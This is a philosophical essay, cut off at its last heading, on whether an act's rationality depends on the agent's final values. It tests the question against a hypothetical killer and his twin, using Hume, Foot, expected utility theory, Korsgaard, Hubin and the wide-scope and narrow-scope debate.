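# Whether the rationality of an action depends on the agent's values

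## The question and the senses of "rational"

Practical reason is the capacity people use to work out, by reflection, what to do. Philosophers disagree about whether its standards let people criticise their ends or cover only the choice of means to ends they already have (Wallace and Kiesewetter 2024, *Practical Reason*). Someone who competently pursues monstrous ends makes a mistake of reasoning on the first view but not on the second. If he has made a mistake, better reasoning might in principle correct it, and some people hope the same is true of AI systems.

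Suppose a man wants to kill many strangers for its own sake, not for money, fame or revenge. He does not think the strangers threaten anyone. His beliefs are true, he has good evidence for them, and he plans well. He has no stronger desire, and he does not believe he ought to refrain.

Each of these details blocks an easy verdict. A man who killed under a delusion would have gone wrong in his beliefs. A man who most wanted a quiet family life, and killed anyway, would be wrecking his own purposes. A man who thought he ought not to kill, and intended to do it regardless, would also be at odds with himself: the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts refusing to intend what one believes one ought to intend as a kind of incoherence, separate from any failure to take means to ends. With all of that gone, only the end itself remains to object to. (Whether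 anyone like this could exist is itself in dispute.)

The phrase "for its own sake" marks a final value, or final end, which is something an agent wants other than as a means to something else. An instrumental value is something the agent wants only for what it leads to. Someone who gives his sister penicillin to save her life values the penicillin instrumentally and her life as a final value. If he learned that penicillin would not help, he would stop valuing the drug but still want her to live. The essay *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, which uses "terminal" for "final", treats the two as separate types in a decision system, like whole numbers and decimals in a programming language that never converts one into the other. The killer's wish is final in this sense, so correcting the killer's beliefs about what the killing would lead to would not remove the basis for the wish.

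### What value-relativity claims

The claim at issue is that rationality is value-relative. We can test it on an act by comparing two agents who have the same beliefs and circumstances but different final values. If the act is rational for one and irrational for the other, its rationality depends on values.

Suppose the killer has a twin who shares all his beliefs and his situation, but who wants strangers to live more than he wants anything else. If the twin carried out the killings, he would destroy what he most cares about, and every party to the debate would call that irrational. The parties therefore disagree only about the killer. If his act is rational, value-relativity holds for mass killing. If it is irrational too, the difference between his values and his twin's does not affect whether the killings are rational.

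Everyone accepts that the rationality of an action depends on the agent's values when those values are harmless tastes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) describes Max and Caroline deciding whether to eat at a restaurant that serves onion rings. Someone who loves onion rings has a reason to go that someone who can't stand them lacks, and nobody thinks either person is reasoning badly.

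Even philosophers who deny that desires are a source of reasons can agree. Derek Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, holds that no reasons come from desires, but he allows that getting what they want may please people, that missing it may distress or distract them, and that these further facts give them reasons. On his account, the lover of onion rings should go because she will enjoy the meal. This complicates the test slightly, since changing what people want usually changes what they enjoy, and enjoyment looks like part of the circumstances. It seems fairest to let such effects vary with the values. Otherwise philosophers who share Parfit's view would have to deny the restaurant case, which they don't want to do.

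It is therefore common ground that the rationality of some acts depends on the agent's values. The open question is whether any act could be rational given some set of final values, or whether some acts, with mass killing the obvious candidate, are irrational whatever the agent wants.

### Three meanings of "separate from values"

People on opposite sides of this question can use the same sentence, "rationality is separate from values", and mean different things by it:

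- Reason does not judge final values. Its standards apply to beliefs and to the choice of means.
- No values could make this act rational. The standards of reason do not bend to what the agent happens to want.
- An agent's values do not fix what the agent ought to do.

Anyone who holds that final values are beyond rational criticism has good grounds to call the killing rational, since the killer's beliefs are true, his means suit his end, and the plan conflicts with nothing he wants more. The twin's act is irrational because it frustrates his own end. On this view, the same act with the same beliefs is rational for one agent and irrational for the other, as value-relativity implies.

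The argument needs a further premise, that ends give people some reason to take the means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality points out that if the only truth about reasons were that they pass from ends to means, there would seem to be no practical reasons at all, because there would be none to pass on. Philosophers in the tradition of David Hume usually hold that the agent's desires provide the initial reasons.

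"No values could make this act rational" means that the rationality of this act doesn't depend at all on the agent's values, so the killer and his twin get the same verdict. Two people can therefore both say that rationality is separate from values and still disagree about the case they were discussing.

Someone who thinks that values do not determine what an agent ought to do can accept either verdict about the killer. They can even say that the killer acts rationally but ought not to act that way. This sounds contradictory only if acting rationally means the same thing as doing what one ought to do, and many philosophers think it does not.

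### Coherence and responding to reasons

Chater (2025) writes in *Foundations of Rationality* that rationality is among the most central concepts in cognitive science and among the least well defined, and that in some contexts people use the word interchangeably with "intelligence" or "reasonableness". Philosophers commonly distinguish two senses of the word.

Structural rationality is coherence among an agent's own beliefs, desires and intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) gives the example of someone who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that this requires getting on her bike now, and does not intend to get on the bike. The fault is formal, so the same pattern is irrational in this sense for any end and any means, whether the end is shopping or murder.

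Substantive rationality is responding correctly to the reasons one has. A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or attitude. When people say it is irrational to bet one's life savings on a horse race, they usually mean that there are strong reasons against the bet. This criticism applies whether or not the gambler's attitudes are coherent.

*Which Reasons?* (Fogal and Worsnip 2021) illustrates the difference between the two senses with an example. Talia intends to count the blades of grass in her garden. The counting gives her no great pleasure, serves no other worthwhile purpose and takes time she could spend better, so it is natural to call her irrational for intending it. She also knows that she must keep track of her running total, but she can't be bothered to. This is a different kind of mistake, because her attitudes clash with one another even though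 she has no good reason to keep track of a pointless count. If she kept a careful tally, her attitudes would be coherent, but she would still have no good reason to count the grass. The killer's attitudes are also coherent, so the question is whether anything counts in favour of his project and, if so, whether it outweighs what counts against it.

The reasons that matter here depend on what the agent is in a position to know. Fogal and Worsnip compare two people who drink petrol in the belief that it is gin and tonic. Drinking it is not irrational for the one whose barman served him a convincing imitation, but it is for the one who found the glass in a mechanic's garage, smelling of petrol. Parfit similarly holds that facts provide reasons, while the rationality of an act depends on the agent's beliefs. A man who falsely believes his hotel is on fire may rationally jump into the canal, although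 he has no reason to jump. Parfit adds that when the agent knows the relevant facts, what he has reason to do and what he can rationally do are the same. The killer knows the relevant facts, so ignorance cannot excuse him or explain the disagreement about him.

Some philosophers, including John Broome, use the word "rational" only for coherence. They accept that people have reasons and ought to act on them, but deny that failing to do so is in itself irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality treats it as debatable how much of this disagreement is just about the word. Most epistemologists, by contrast, call a belief that goes against the evidence irrational, however well it fits with the believer's other beliefs.

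### The madman and the button

Theories of reasons differ on where reasons come from. Parfit defines desire-based theories as those on which all practical reasons come from the agent's desires or aims. In one version, people have a reason to do something if and only if it might help fulfil a desire they now have. In another, they have a reason if and only if they would be motivated to do it if they knew the relevant facts and had deliberated. On value-based theories, reasons come from facts about what is good or worth achieving.

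The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality illustrates the difference with a madman whose strongest intrinsic desire is to set off a nuclear war. He knows that intending to press a certain button is both necessary and sufficient for this, and he intends to press it. His intention is locally coherent because it fits his end, and globally coherent because it fits his attitudes as a whole. A smoker who most wants to be healthy, but out of habit intends to have a cigarette and therefore intends to light up, is only locally coherent. On a desire-based theory, the madman ought to intend to press the button, but on a value-based theory this is presumably false, because a nuclear war is not worth bringing about even if he wants one.

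The killer differs from the madman only in what he wants. Two people can agree on how all the killer's attitudes relate to one another, and that he is coherent, but still disagree about whether he ought to go ahead.

It is irrational not to intend the means one believes necessary to one's end. In *Impartial Reason* (1983), Stephen Darwall denied that a person who is irrational in this way must be ignoring a reason that comes from the end, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality recounts. If every end supplied such a reason, a man could give himself a strong reason to commit murder just by making it his end. Darwall held that incoherence is a distinct kind of fault, and that a would-be killer can be incoherent without having any reason to kill.

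Desire-based and value-based theories both have many defenders despite these differences. Parfit's explanation is that the theories partly agree in most ordinary cases, since most of what people want is in some way worth having. They may still disagree about how strong a reason is, and they disagree most deeply about whether there are reasons for having one's aims. Ordinary examples seldom reveal this deepest disagreement, but the killer's case does, because it is hard to name anything in favour of his aim except that he has it.

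### Why morality need not be relative

It may seem to follow that if killing is rational for the killer, it is right for him. It doesn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on reasons for action sets out three claims that cannot all be true:

- A person has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire of his.
- If an act is wrong for a person, he has a reason not to do it.
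- Some acts are wrong for everyone, whatever they want.

Suppose that refraining would serve none of the killer's desires. If people have reason to do only what serves their desires, he has no reason to refrain. If an act is also wrong only when the agent has a reason not to do it, then the killing is not wrong, which contradicts the claim that some acts are wrong for everyone. The contradiction depends on this link between wrongness and reasons, because without it the killing can be wrong even if the killer has no reason to refrain. The link is a weaker claim related to moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason, so that a fully rational agent would comply with them.

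Philippa Foot took this way out in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (1972). A person who rejects morality because he sees no reason to obey it, she wrote, "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". She understood irrational actions as those in which someone defeats his own purposes, and an immoral person need not do that. She supported the point by pointing to how people use the word "should". If you tell a traveller that he should take a certain train and then find out that he is going somewhere else, you will probably have to take the advice back. You don't have to take back a moral "should" when the person turns out not to care. The same is true of a rule of etiquette, yet hardly anyone thinks that etiquette gives a reason to people who are indifferent to it. So a standard can apply to everyone without giving everyone a reason to comply.

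Even then, Foot did not think that all reasons depend on desires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philippa Foot* (2018), she held that self-interest gives people reasons whatever they desire, so a killer who ruined his own life by killing might count as irrational for that reason. Her critics complained that she had left morality with no answer to people who lacked the right desires. She later changed her mind, and in a passage quoted in the forum thread *Furthering Philippa Foot* she accepted a related charge, that she had reintroduced subjectivity in her account of rationality while insisting that right and wrong were objective. The charge may be fair, but two views can fit together awkwardly and still be consistent, and their consistency is enough to block the inference from value-relative rationality to relative morality.

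Other philosophers kept the link between wrongness and reasons but gave up other common assumptions about morality. Gilbert Harman accepted a form of moral relativism. J. L. Mackie concluded that moral claims are systematically false, because they presuppose reasons that do not exist.

### The main views and the killer

Several positions reach a verdict against the killer for other reasons. Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, holds that certain principles are built into rational agency and so bind anyone who acts. Michael Smith expects that all agents would end up with the same desires, whatever they started with, if they had full information and resolved the conflicts among their desires. Richard Joyce replies that their final desires would depend on their initial ones. Expressivists, as Wallace and Kiesewetter describe them, hold that judgements about what someone ought to do express the speaker's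 own desires, sentiments or plans, and are not literally true or false.

Most of the verdicts below apply a general position to the killer. "Reason to refrain" means most reason, all things considered.

| View | Is the killing rational for him? | Has he most reason to refrain? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire-based theory | Yes, if it best serves his desires | No |
| Foot in 1972 | Not necessarily irrational | Perhaps not, though the act is wrong |
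| Rationality as coherence only (Broome) | Yes | A separate question |
| Two kinds of rationality (Fogal and Worsnip) | Structurally yes; substantively no, if his reasons are against it | Depends on what reasons there are |
| Value-based theory (Parfit) | No | Yes, whatever he wants |
| Kantian constructivism (Korsgaard) | No | Yes |
| Convergence of informed desires (Smith) | No, if informed agents would converge on desires opposed to killing | Yes, on the same condition |
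| Expressivism | The answer expresses the speaker's attitude | The same |

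## The view that rationality serves whatever the agent values

Instrumentalism is the view that instrumental rationality is the whole of practical rationality, so that final values cannot be rational or irrational. The usual source for the view is a short section of David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), though it is doubtful that Hume himself was an instrumentalist.

### Hume's argument

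In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reason and passion do not conflict. Moralists before him had often described virtue as the victory of reason over passion. His first argument is about what moves people to act, and his second is about truth.

Hume says that reasoning either traces relations among ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay his debts, and the arithmetic alone would not move him to act. The same is true of knowledge of causes. If a man expects pain from something, he feels averse to it, and his reasoning extends the aversion to whatever would cause that thing. If he cared about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that one leads to the other would not move him. Hume infers that reason alone never produces an action. He adds that it cannot prevent one either, because only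 a contrary impulse can hold back an impulse, and reason alone cannot produce one. He therefore calls reason the "slave of the passions".

All of this is about motivation, and it leaves open whether ends can deserve criticism. A criticism might be correct and still fail to move the person it is aimed at. Hume's second argument is the one that bears on the killer:

1. A judgement can conflict with truth because it represents things as being a certain way, and they may not be that way.
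2. A passion represents nothing. A man's anger no more refers to something else than his thirst does, or his being more than five feet tall.
3. A passion therefore cannot conflict with truth or reason.
4. Judgements often accompany passions, and they can be false. A man may fear something that does not exist, or choose means that will not achieve his end.
5. Even then, strictly speaking, the judgement is unreasonable and the passion is not.

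Hume applies this view to both extreme selfishness and extreme self-sacrifice. He writes that it is not contrary to reason to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching ...", or to choose one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease. Nor is it contrary to reason, he says, to prefer what one admits is one's lesser good.

This account easily accommodates desires that rest on false beliefs. A man who wants a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops wanting it when someone convinces him that it isn't. The killer's wish rests on no such mistake, so Hume's argument gives us no grounds for calling it unreasonable.

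Hume's second step looks wrong as it stands, since anger is directed at someone or something, while being five feet tall is not. But Hume may need less than he claims. Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, repeats a comparison that goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, between a shopping list and the record that a detective makes while watching the shopper. A mismatch with the basket makes the detective's record wrong, but it does not make the shopping list false. Like the shopping list, desires have a content but do not become false when the world fails to match it.

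That preserves the claim that desires cannot be false. To conclude that they also cannot be contrary to reason, we have to assume that only what is false can be contrary to reason. Hume more or less assumes this, but Parfit and the Kantians deny it.

Hume also offers an explanation for why so many people disagree with him. Some passions, including benevolence, the love of life and kindness to children, disturb the mind so little that people mistake them for reasoning. If he is right, someone who feels sure that reason forbids a killing spree may only be noticing her own steady concern for other people. But her conviction could have this source whether or not it is true, so Hume's explanation is only weak evidence against it.

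### Later instrumentalists

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on instrumental rationality uses an example of Broome's to illustrate a gap in Hume's account. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he can escape only through the open window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing happily until the flames reach him. None of his beliefs is false, so Hume would have to say either that this cannot happen or that it is not irrational. Yet the man seems plainly to have failed to take the means to his end. For such reasons, many philosophers read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason in general, who thought that reason has standards for beliefs but not for actions. Others dispute that reading, but either way, instrumentalists need a standard for actions that Hume did not give them.

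Bertrand Russell stated a version of this view in *Human Society in Ethics and Politics* (1954). By "reason" he meant choosing the right means to an end that one wishes to achieve, and he held that it has nothing to do with choosing ends. The economist Herbert Simon, in *Reason in Human Affairs* (1983), compared reason to a gun for hire that people can use for any goals they have, good or bad. These are statements of the view more than arguments for it.

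Fehige argues for this view, beginning with two cases. One man wants to get rid of his toothache, knows that only an aspirin would help, has no other project that the tablet would interfere with, and still does not find it advisable to take one. A second man knows that taking an aspirin would fulfil no desire of his, past, present or future. The first man seems to be overlooking a reason he has, but it is hard to think of anything we could say to the second if he asked why he should take the tablet. So whether a person has a reason to do something seems to vary with his desires.

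Aspirin is a favorable example for an instrumentalist, though. Philosophers who believe that some reasons do not depend on desires would look for them in cases where other people's lives are at stake. Fehige accepts that every alleged exception deserves consideration.

Fehige's more ambitious argument starts from welfare. Nothing makes a person's life go better, he says, unless it engages her own mind in some way. Pleasure does this, but so does getting what she wants. He imagines a dying writer who spends her last months in pain finishing a book because she wants people to read it after her death. Someone who throws the typescript away the minute she dies has harmed her, Fehige thinks, although she will never feel it. He also argues that people always desire their own pleasure, so welfare is just the fulfilment of desires. Since he holds that a person is irrational if she believes an act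 is best for her and doesn't do it, he concludes that it is rational to do what one believes will best fulfil one's desires.

The argument implies that strangers' deaths are good for the killer simply because he wants them. Some readers will accept this. Anyone who thinks his life goes badly for him, however much he gets what he wants, will reject the premise about welfare, and without that premise the conclusion does not follow.

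Much also depends on what a desire is. Fehige asks why a mere tendency to do something should give anyone a reason to do it, or why it would help if scientists found that a quiver in the pineal gland caused the action. He therefore defines desires by feeling. Roughly, a person desires something if, when awake, sober and undistracted, she would be happier fully picturing it than fully picturing its opposite. If the killer has only imagined his attack vaguely, and would recoil if he pictured it in full, then on this definition he does not want to kill anyone and is mistaken about his own ends. But Fehige accepts that two people may picture the same thing fully and one may lose interest while the other, just as rationally, does not.

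He thinks it would be presumptuous for a theory of rationality to favour collecting stamps over collecting coins. He is equally tolerant of people who want to count blades of grass or drink paint, as long as they have set their hearts on it and nothing else they want is at stake. In his view, reason, like the state, should not discriminate between such aims. This comparison works less well for the killer, because tolerant states forbid murder. An instrumentalist can answer that the state has its own reasons for forbidding murder, as do the people the killer might target, but that the dispute is about what reasons the killer has.

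### Expected utility

"Take the means to your ends" does not tell anyone how to weigh a likely gain against an unlikely disaster. Expected utility theory does. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic version in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, first published in 1944. They considered preferences among lotteries, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. In the usual modern presentation, the agent's preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

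- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, the agent prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, for the agent, as getting B for certain. Someone who would not accept even the smallest risk of a certain outcome, whatever the prize, breaks this condition.
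- **Independence.** If the agent prefers A to B, the agent also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, when the rest of the lottery is the same in both cases.

The representation theorem connects these conditions with numbers. An agent's preferences meet all four if and only if we can assign a number, or utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

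EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An agent's preferences determine its utilities except for the choice of a zero and a unit, which is arbitrary, as it is for Celsius and Fahrenheit. So if one agent has a utility of −1000 for some outcome and another has 100, it does not follow that the first hates it ten times as much as the second likes it. Utilities summarise an agent's preferences, whatever those are about, and are not a further thing that the agent wants, like pleasure or money.

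None of the axioms restricts what the outcomes are. Take someone whose preferences meet all four, and swap "the strangers live" with "the strangers die" wherever they appear in her preferences. The new set has exactly the same pattern as the old one, so it meets the axioms too. As far as the theorem goes, then, every coherent friend of humanity has a coherent mirror image. (Some philosophers think that coherence in a richer sense does limit what an agent can value.)

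Even transitivity rules out very little until we know what the agent cares about. The standard objection to circular preferences is that they turn people into money pumps. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dollar each time to swap C for B, B for A and A for C, and end up where she started with three dollars less. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares her with Arnold, who visits a spa that charges a dollar to enter each room. He sits in the Jacuzzi, moves to the sauna, goes for a swim and then pays to get back into the Jacuzzi. Arnold behaves just as she does, but nobody thinks he is irrational, because we assume he enjoys the change. To call only her irrational, we have to assume something about what the two of them want.

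### Three agents

So far the killer has faced no risk. Now suppose his attack has a 0.6 chance of success. He escapes if it succeeds and spends the rest of his life in prison if it fails, and people die in either case. Suppose also that three agents all know this and share all their other beliefs.

Agent 1 is the killer. He wants the deaths, but would rather refrain than end up in prison. Agent 2 is the twin who wants strangers to live. Agent 3 resembles Agent 1 except that he dreads prison much more. Setting the utility of refraining at 0 for each of them, we can work out the expected utility of the attack:

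- Agent 1: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−50) = 60 − 20 = 40
- Agent 2: 0.6 × (−1000) + 0.4 × (−1050) = −600 − 420 = −1020
- Agent 3: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−200) = 60 − 80 = −20

| | Utility of success | Utility of failure | Expected utility of attacking | Rational choice | Chance of success above which attacking is rational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 100 | −50 | 40 | Attack | 1/3 |
| Agent 2 | −1000 | −1050 | −1020 | Refrain | None |
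| Agent 3 | 100 | −200 | −20 | Refrain | 2/3 |

So the attack is rational for Agent 1 and irrational for the other two, as value-relativity implies.

An instrumentalist can sometimes criticise a killer who wants to kill, although some people suppose this is impossible. If Agent 3, for example, loses his temper and attacks, he acts irrationally by his own standards, because he gives up something he prefers for a gamble he likes less.

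A killer may also go wrong by having a false belief about his chances. Suppose Agent 1 thinks he has a 0.6 chance of escape because he is fond of his plan, while the evidence supports only 0.3. At 0.3 the attack is worth 30 − 35 = −5 to him, so he should refrain. In Hubin's terms, the attack suits his values given his actual beliefs, but not given the beliefs it would be reasonable for him to have.

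His ends may also conflict. Suppose Agent 1 wants to go on living with his daughter but would have to leave her even if he escaped. If losing her lowers the value of either outcome by 50 on his own scale, success is now worth 50 and failure −100, so the expected value of the attack is (0.6 × 50) − (0.4 × 100) = −10. He should then refrain, although he wants the deaths as much as before.

A would-be killer may also foresee that he will regret it. How much this matters depends on which desires count. In the version of the theory that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, only present desires count, so his future horror gives him a reason to refrain only if he now cares about avoiding it. Fehige assumes for simplicity that past and future desires count as well, but admits that the truth may be messier. On that assumption, a young man who knows he will spend forty years wishing he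 had not killed anyone has a reason to refrain, even if he does not care about his future self today.

Instrumentalists can criticise an end to a limited extent. Hubin describes Amelia, who values a healthy relationship with her overbearing mother for its own sake. She could have one only by giving up everything else she wants, but as long as she values it, she keeps wasting effort on it. She would achieve more of her other ends if she stopped valuing the relationship. Similarly, a man whose wish to kill keeps ruining his life may have good instrumental reasons to get rid of the wish.

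These criticisms all depend on the killer's own concerns. The victims' deaths count against the act only if he minds them. If a better getaway car raises Agent 3's chance of escape to 0.7, the attack is worth 70 − 60 = 10 to him and becomes rational. Agent 2 would get −1000 even if he were certain to escape, so better odds could not make the attack rational for him. Many people will feel that a theory on which Agent 3 should refrain because of prison gives the right verdict for the wrong reason. An instrumentalist can reply, as Foot did in 1972, that a charge of irrationality isn't meant to explain what makes someone a villain.

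### Korsgaard's objection and Hubin's reply

Most philosophers treat the instrumental principle, that one must take the means to one's ends, as uncontroversial, and argue about whether there is more to practical reason. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, objects that those who think there is nothing more cannot explain the instrumental principle itself.

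Part of Korsgaard's objection is that Humeans leave no room for failing to follow the instrumental principle. As Hubin quotes her, she reads Hume as holding that a person's end is whatever he wants most, and that his actions show what he wants most. If that were so, Agent 3's attack would prove that he wanted to attack more than he wanted to stay out of prison, and he would have followed the principle after all. Everyone else would follow it too, whatever they did, and a principle that nobody can violate cannot guide anyone.

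An instrumentalist can avoid this by separating a person's ends from what he in fact pursues. Korsgaard sees two ways to do so. His ends might be what he has reason to want, but then ends themselves can be rational or irrational, which instrumentalists deny. Or his ends might be what he "really" wants, as opposed to what tempts him at the moment. In that case reason must require people to do what they really want, and the instrumental principle doesn't include that requirement.

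The other part of the objection concerns authority. *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* concludes that the instrumental principle cannot stand alone, because unless some principles direct us to adopt certain ends, there can be no requirement to take the means to them. The thought has some appeal outside Kantian circles. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, remarks that there is no genuine requirement to take the means to ends that one merely happens to desire. If Agent 1 merely happens to want strangers dead, it is not obvious why that should make it a failure of reason for him to stay at home. (Korsgaard's own account grounds the principle in the agent's autonomy, which she also takes to support morality.)

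Hubin answers the charge about failure by separating conduct, pursuits and ends. In one version of his example, Amelia keeps saying things that provoke quarrels with her mother, although she neither wants quarrels nor aims at them, so her conduct does not reveal her ends. In another version, she pursues harmony because she mistakenly believes it will make her mother less overbearing. Only standing up to her mother would do that, so what Amelia pursues does not serve her end. In both cases, an instrumentalist can say that she should act differently.

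Hubin traces the trouble to the doctrine of revealed preference, which holds that preferring one thing to another is simply choosing it, or being disposed to choose it. Combined with expected utility theory, the doctrine implies that people always maximise their expected utility, whatever they do. Hubin therefore rejects the doctrine. If Korsgaard's complaint is that instrumentalists cannot call an ultimate end irrational in itself, he replies that this merely restates their view and is not an argument against it.

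To deal with the question of authority, he sets out three claims:

- Practical reason endorses something only because it is instrumental to an agent's ends.
- Ends cannot pass on reasons unless there are reasons for the ends.
- Ends are beyond rational evaluation in themselves.

Together they imply that practical reason supports nothing. Critics conclude that instrumentalists need a further principle to support the ends. Hubin instead rejects the second claim.

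He borrows his model from the philosophy of law. Legal positivists hold that human activity alone makes law, so a statute is valid if legislators enacted it in accordance with some more basic law. This chain must end in a most basic law. Hans Kelsen thought that this law must also be valid, and said that we presuppose its validity. H. L. A. Hart thought this was a confusion. He called the most basic law the rule of recognition. It sets the test for validity in a legal system, is itself neither valid nor invalid, and is law because people accept it. Hart compared it to the metre bar in Paris. We use the bar to check whether other measurements are correct, and it makes no sense to say that we can only assume the bar itself is correct.

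Hubin says a person's ultimate ends are brute facts about her psychology. In his account, calling an act "rationally advisable" for her just means that it stands in the right relation to those ends, so the ends do not need reasons of their own.

Other defenders of desire-based views answer the question about authority differently. *Against All Reason?* contests the existence of an instrumental norm of the kind Korsgaard has in mind. It argues that a satisfactory norm must be one that people could reasonably be expected to follow but could also violate, and that no interpretation meets both conditions. If so, instrumentalists have not accepted a norm that is independent of desire, and nobody can cite such a norm as a precedent for accepting more.

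James Dreier accepts the norm of taking the means to one's ends but gives it a special status. His argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, starts from a Lewis Carroll story in which a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but not its conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The tortoise accepts this too but still won't draw the conclusion, and no number of extra premises will help. Dreier thinks a person who never moved from ends to means would be in a similar position. Giving him the extra end of being instrumentally rational would be useless, because he wouldn't take the means to that either. Accepting the norm is therefore a condition of responding to reasons at all, and Dreier concludes that the only ultimate reasons are instrumental. This doesn't seem to follow, because we can't infer which reasons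 there are from a capacity people may need in order to respond to any.

Hubin seems to be right about the charge concerning failure. His examples are a little easier than Agent 3's case, since Amelia does not know what she is doing wrong, while Agent 3 knows the odds and attacks anyway. To say that Agent 3 has acted against his own preferences, we need a way to find out what he prefers other than watching what he does. Fehige's account of desire, if correct, provides one. If Agent 3 calmly and fully pictured the gamble and the alternative, he would be happier at the prospect of refraining, and this is true of him even while he attacks.

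The question of authority is harder to settle. Hubin's position is consistent, so Korsgaard has not shown that instrumentalism is incoherent. But his position is modest, because when he calls an act rationally advisable, he means only that it best promotes the agent's ends, and he accepts that this does not settle without qualification what to do. He thinks that people have a special relationship to advice based on their own values, but he allows other kinds of assessment, as long as nobody calls them assessments of rational advisability. Some of the disagreement is therefore about how to use the word "rational". I think Korsgaard's objection does show fairly clearly that instrumentalists who want "rational" to mean "what one ought to do, without qualification" need an argument that Hubin does not supply.

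A legal positivist can agree that a statute is valid law and still urge people to break it. Similarly, Hubin says he would urge people whose fundamental values are those of the Nazi Party to act against the reasons they have, in his sense of "reasons". He could give Agent 1 the same advice while agreeing that the attack would be rational for Agent 1.

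## The view that rationality is coherence and does not settle what to do

Hubin can urge Agent 1 not to attack, but he still says Agent 1 has reasons to attack, because he uses "reasons" for whatever serves an agent's ends. Other philosophers agree that Agent 1's attitudes fit together, and that something would be amiss if he kept his ends and beliefs but stayed at home. But they deny that this gives him any reason to kill, because they take rationality to be coherence and treat what he ought to do as a further question.

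John Broome defends a view of this kind in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013), as do T. M. Scanlon in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and Niko Kolodny in *Why Be Rational?* (2005). Alex Worsnip, in *Fitting Things Together* (2021), differs from Broome and Scanlon in holding that coherence and responding to reasons are both genuine kinds of rationality and that neither reduces to the other.

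People can often agree that someone is incoherent even when they disagree about almost everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on structural rationality describes Ravi, who believes that all taxes are illegitimate and also that income taxes are legitimate. A left-liberal thinks he should drop the first belief and an anarcho-capitalist thinks he should drop the second, but both can see that the beliefs conflict. Similarly, we can tell that a man who intends to kill but won't take the steps he thinks necessary is incoherent, without first deciding which of his attitudes he should give up.

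### Narrow and wide scope

It is surprisingly hard to state the rule that such a man breaks. Some abbreviations help:

- E: the killer intends that the strangers die.
- B: he believes that they will die only if he intends, now, to attack.
- M: he intends to attack.
- R(p): rationality requires that p.

If E and B are true of him and M is not, he is incoherent. Two rules would explain why:

Narrow scope: (E & B) → R(M)

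Wide scope: R[(E & B) → M]

They differ only in how much R covers. On the narrow-scope rule, once the killer has the end and the belief, rationality requires him to intend the attack:

1. (E & B) → R(M)
2. E & B
3. Therefore R(M)

If, as seems natural, people ought to do what rationality requires, then the killer ought to intend the attack simply because he has made the strangers' deaths his end. Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and Darwall wanted to avoid it. Beliefs raise the same problem. Broome points out that if believing something gave people a reason to believe whatever it entails, then holding any belief could make it reasonable, since every proposition entails itself.

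The wide-scope rule blocks the argument at the third step. We cannot infer R(M) from R[(E & B) → M] and E & B without factual detachment, the principle that if p is true, and rationality requires that if p then q, then rationality requires that q. Broome and many others reject it.

The wide-scope rule amounts to a ban on one combination of attitudes:

R[not (E & B & not-M)]

An agent can have or lack the three attitudes in eight combinations, and the rule excludes only one. The killer can comply by intending to attack, by giving up his end, or by giving up his belief that the attack is necessary, and the rule does not settle which he should do.

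### What becomes of value-relativity

If we call an act rational whenever it belongs to a coherent set of attitudes, the killer's attack counts as rational. His twin, who most wants strangers to live, would be incoherent if he intended the same attack knowing what it would do. So in this sense of "rational", whether an act is rational depends on the agent's values.

This claim is much weaker than it was for instrumentalists, though, because the agent's values alone don't settle whether the act is rational. If the twin somehow came to intend the attack, he could become coherent equally well by dropping the plan or by ceasing to care about strangers. Likewise, the killer's values don't commit him to killing, since he can always change them.

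Wanting something is also different from intending it. Jonathan Way, in an entry on instrumental rationality for the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that people are not necessarily irrational when they fail to take the means to ends they merely desire. Someone may want to finish a paper tonight and also want to see a film on its last night, but be unable to do both. A man could therefore want strangers dead all his life and know exactly how to bring it about, yet break neither version of the rule because he never intends it.

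An expected utility theorist will reply that preferences matter even without intentions. On the figures in the previous section, the attack is worth 40 to Agent 1 and refraining is worth 0, so he goes against his own preferences if he stays at home. But we can also give the requirement to follow one's preferences wide scope, as Darwall did in 1983. It then forbids Agent 1 from combining those preferences and beliefs with staying at home, and he can comply either by attacking or by changing his preferences.

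The wide-scope view also poses a problem for the desire-based theories that instrumentalists usually hold. If people ought to avoid incoherence, there is at least one thing that everyone ought to do regardless of what they want. Way thinks this challenges such theories but does not refute them, because there might be some desire, or range of desires, that every rational agent has and that coherence serves, though this can't just be assumed.

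### The case for narrow scope

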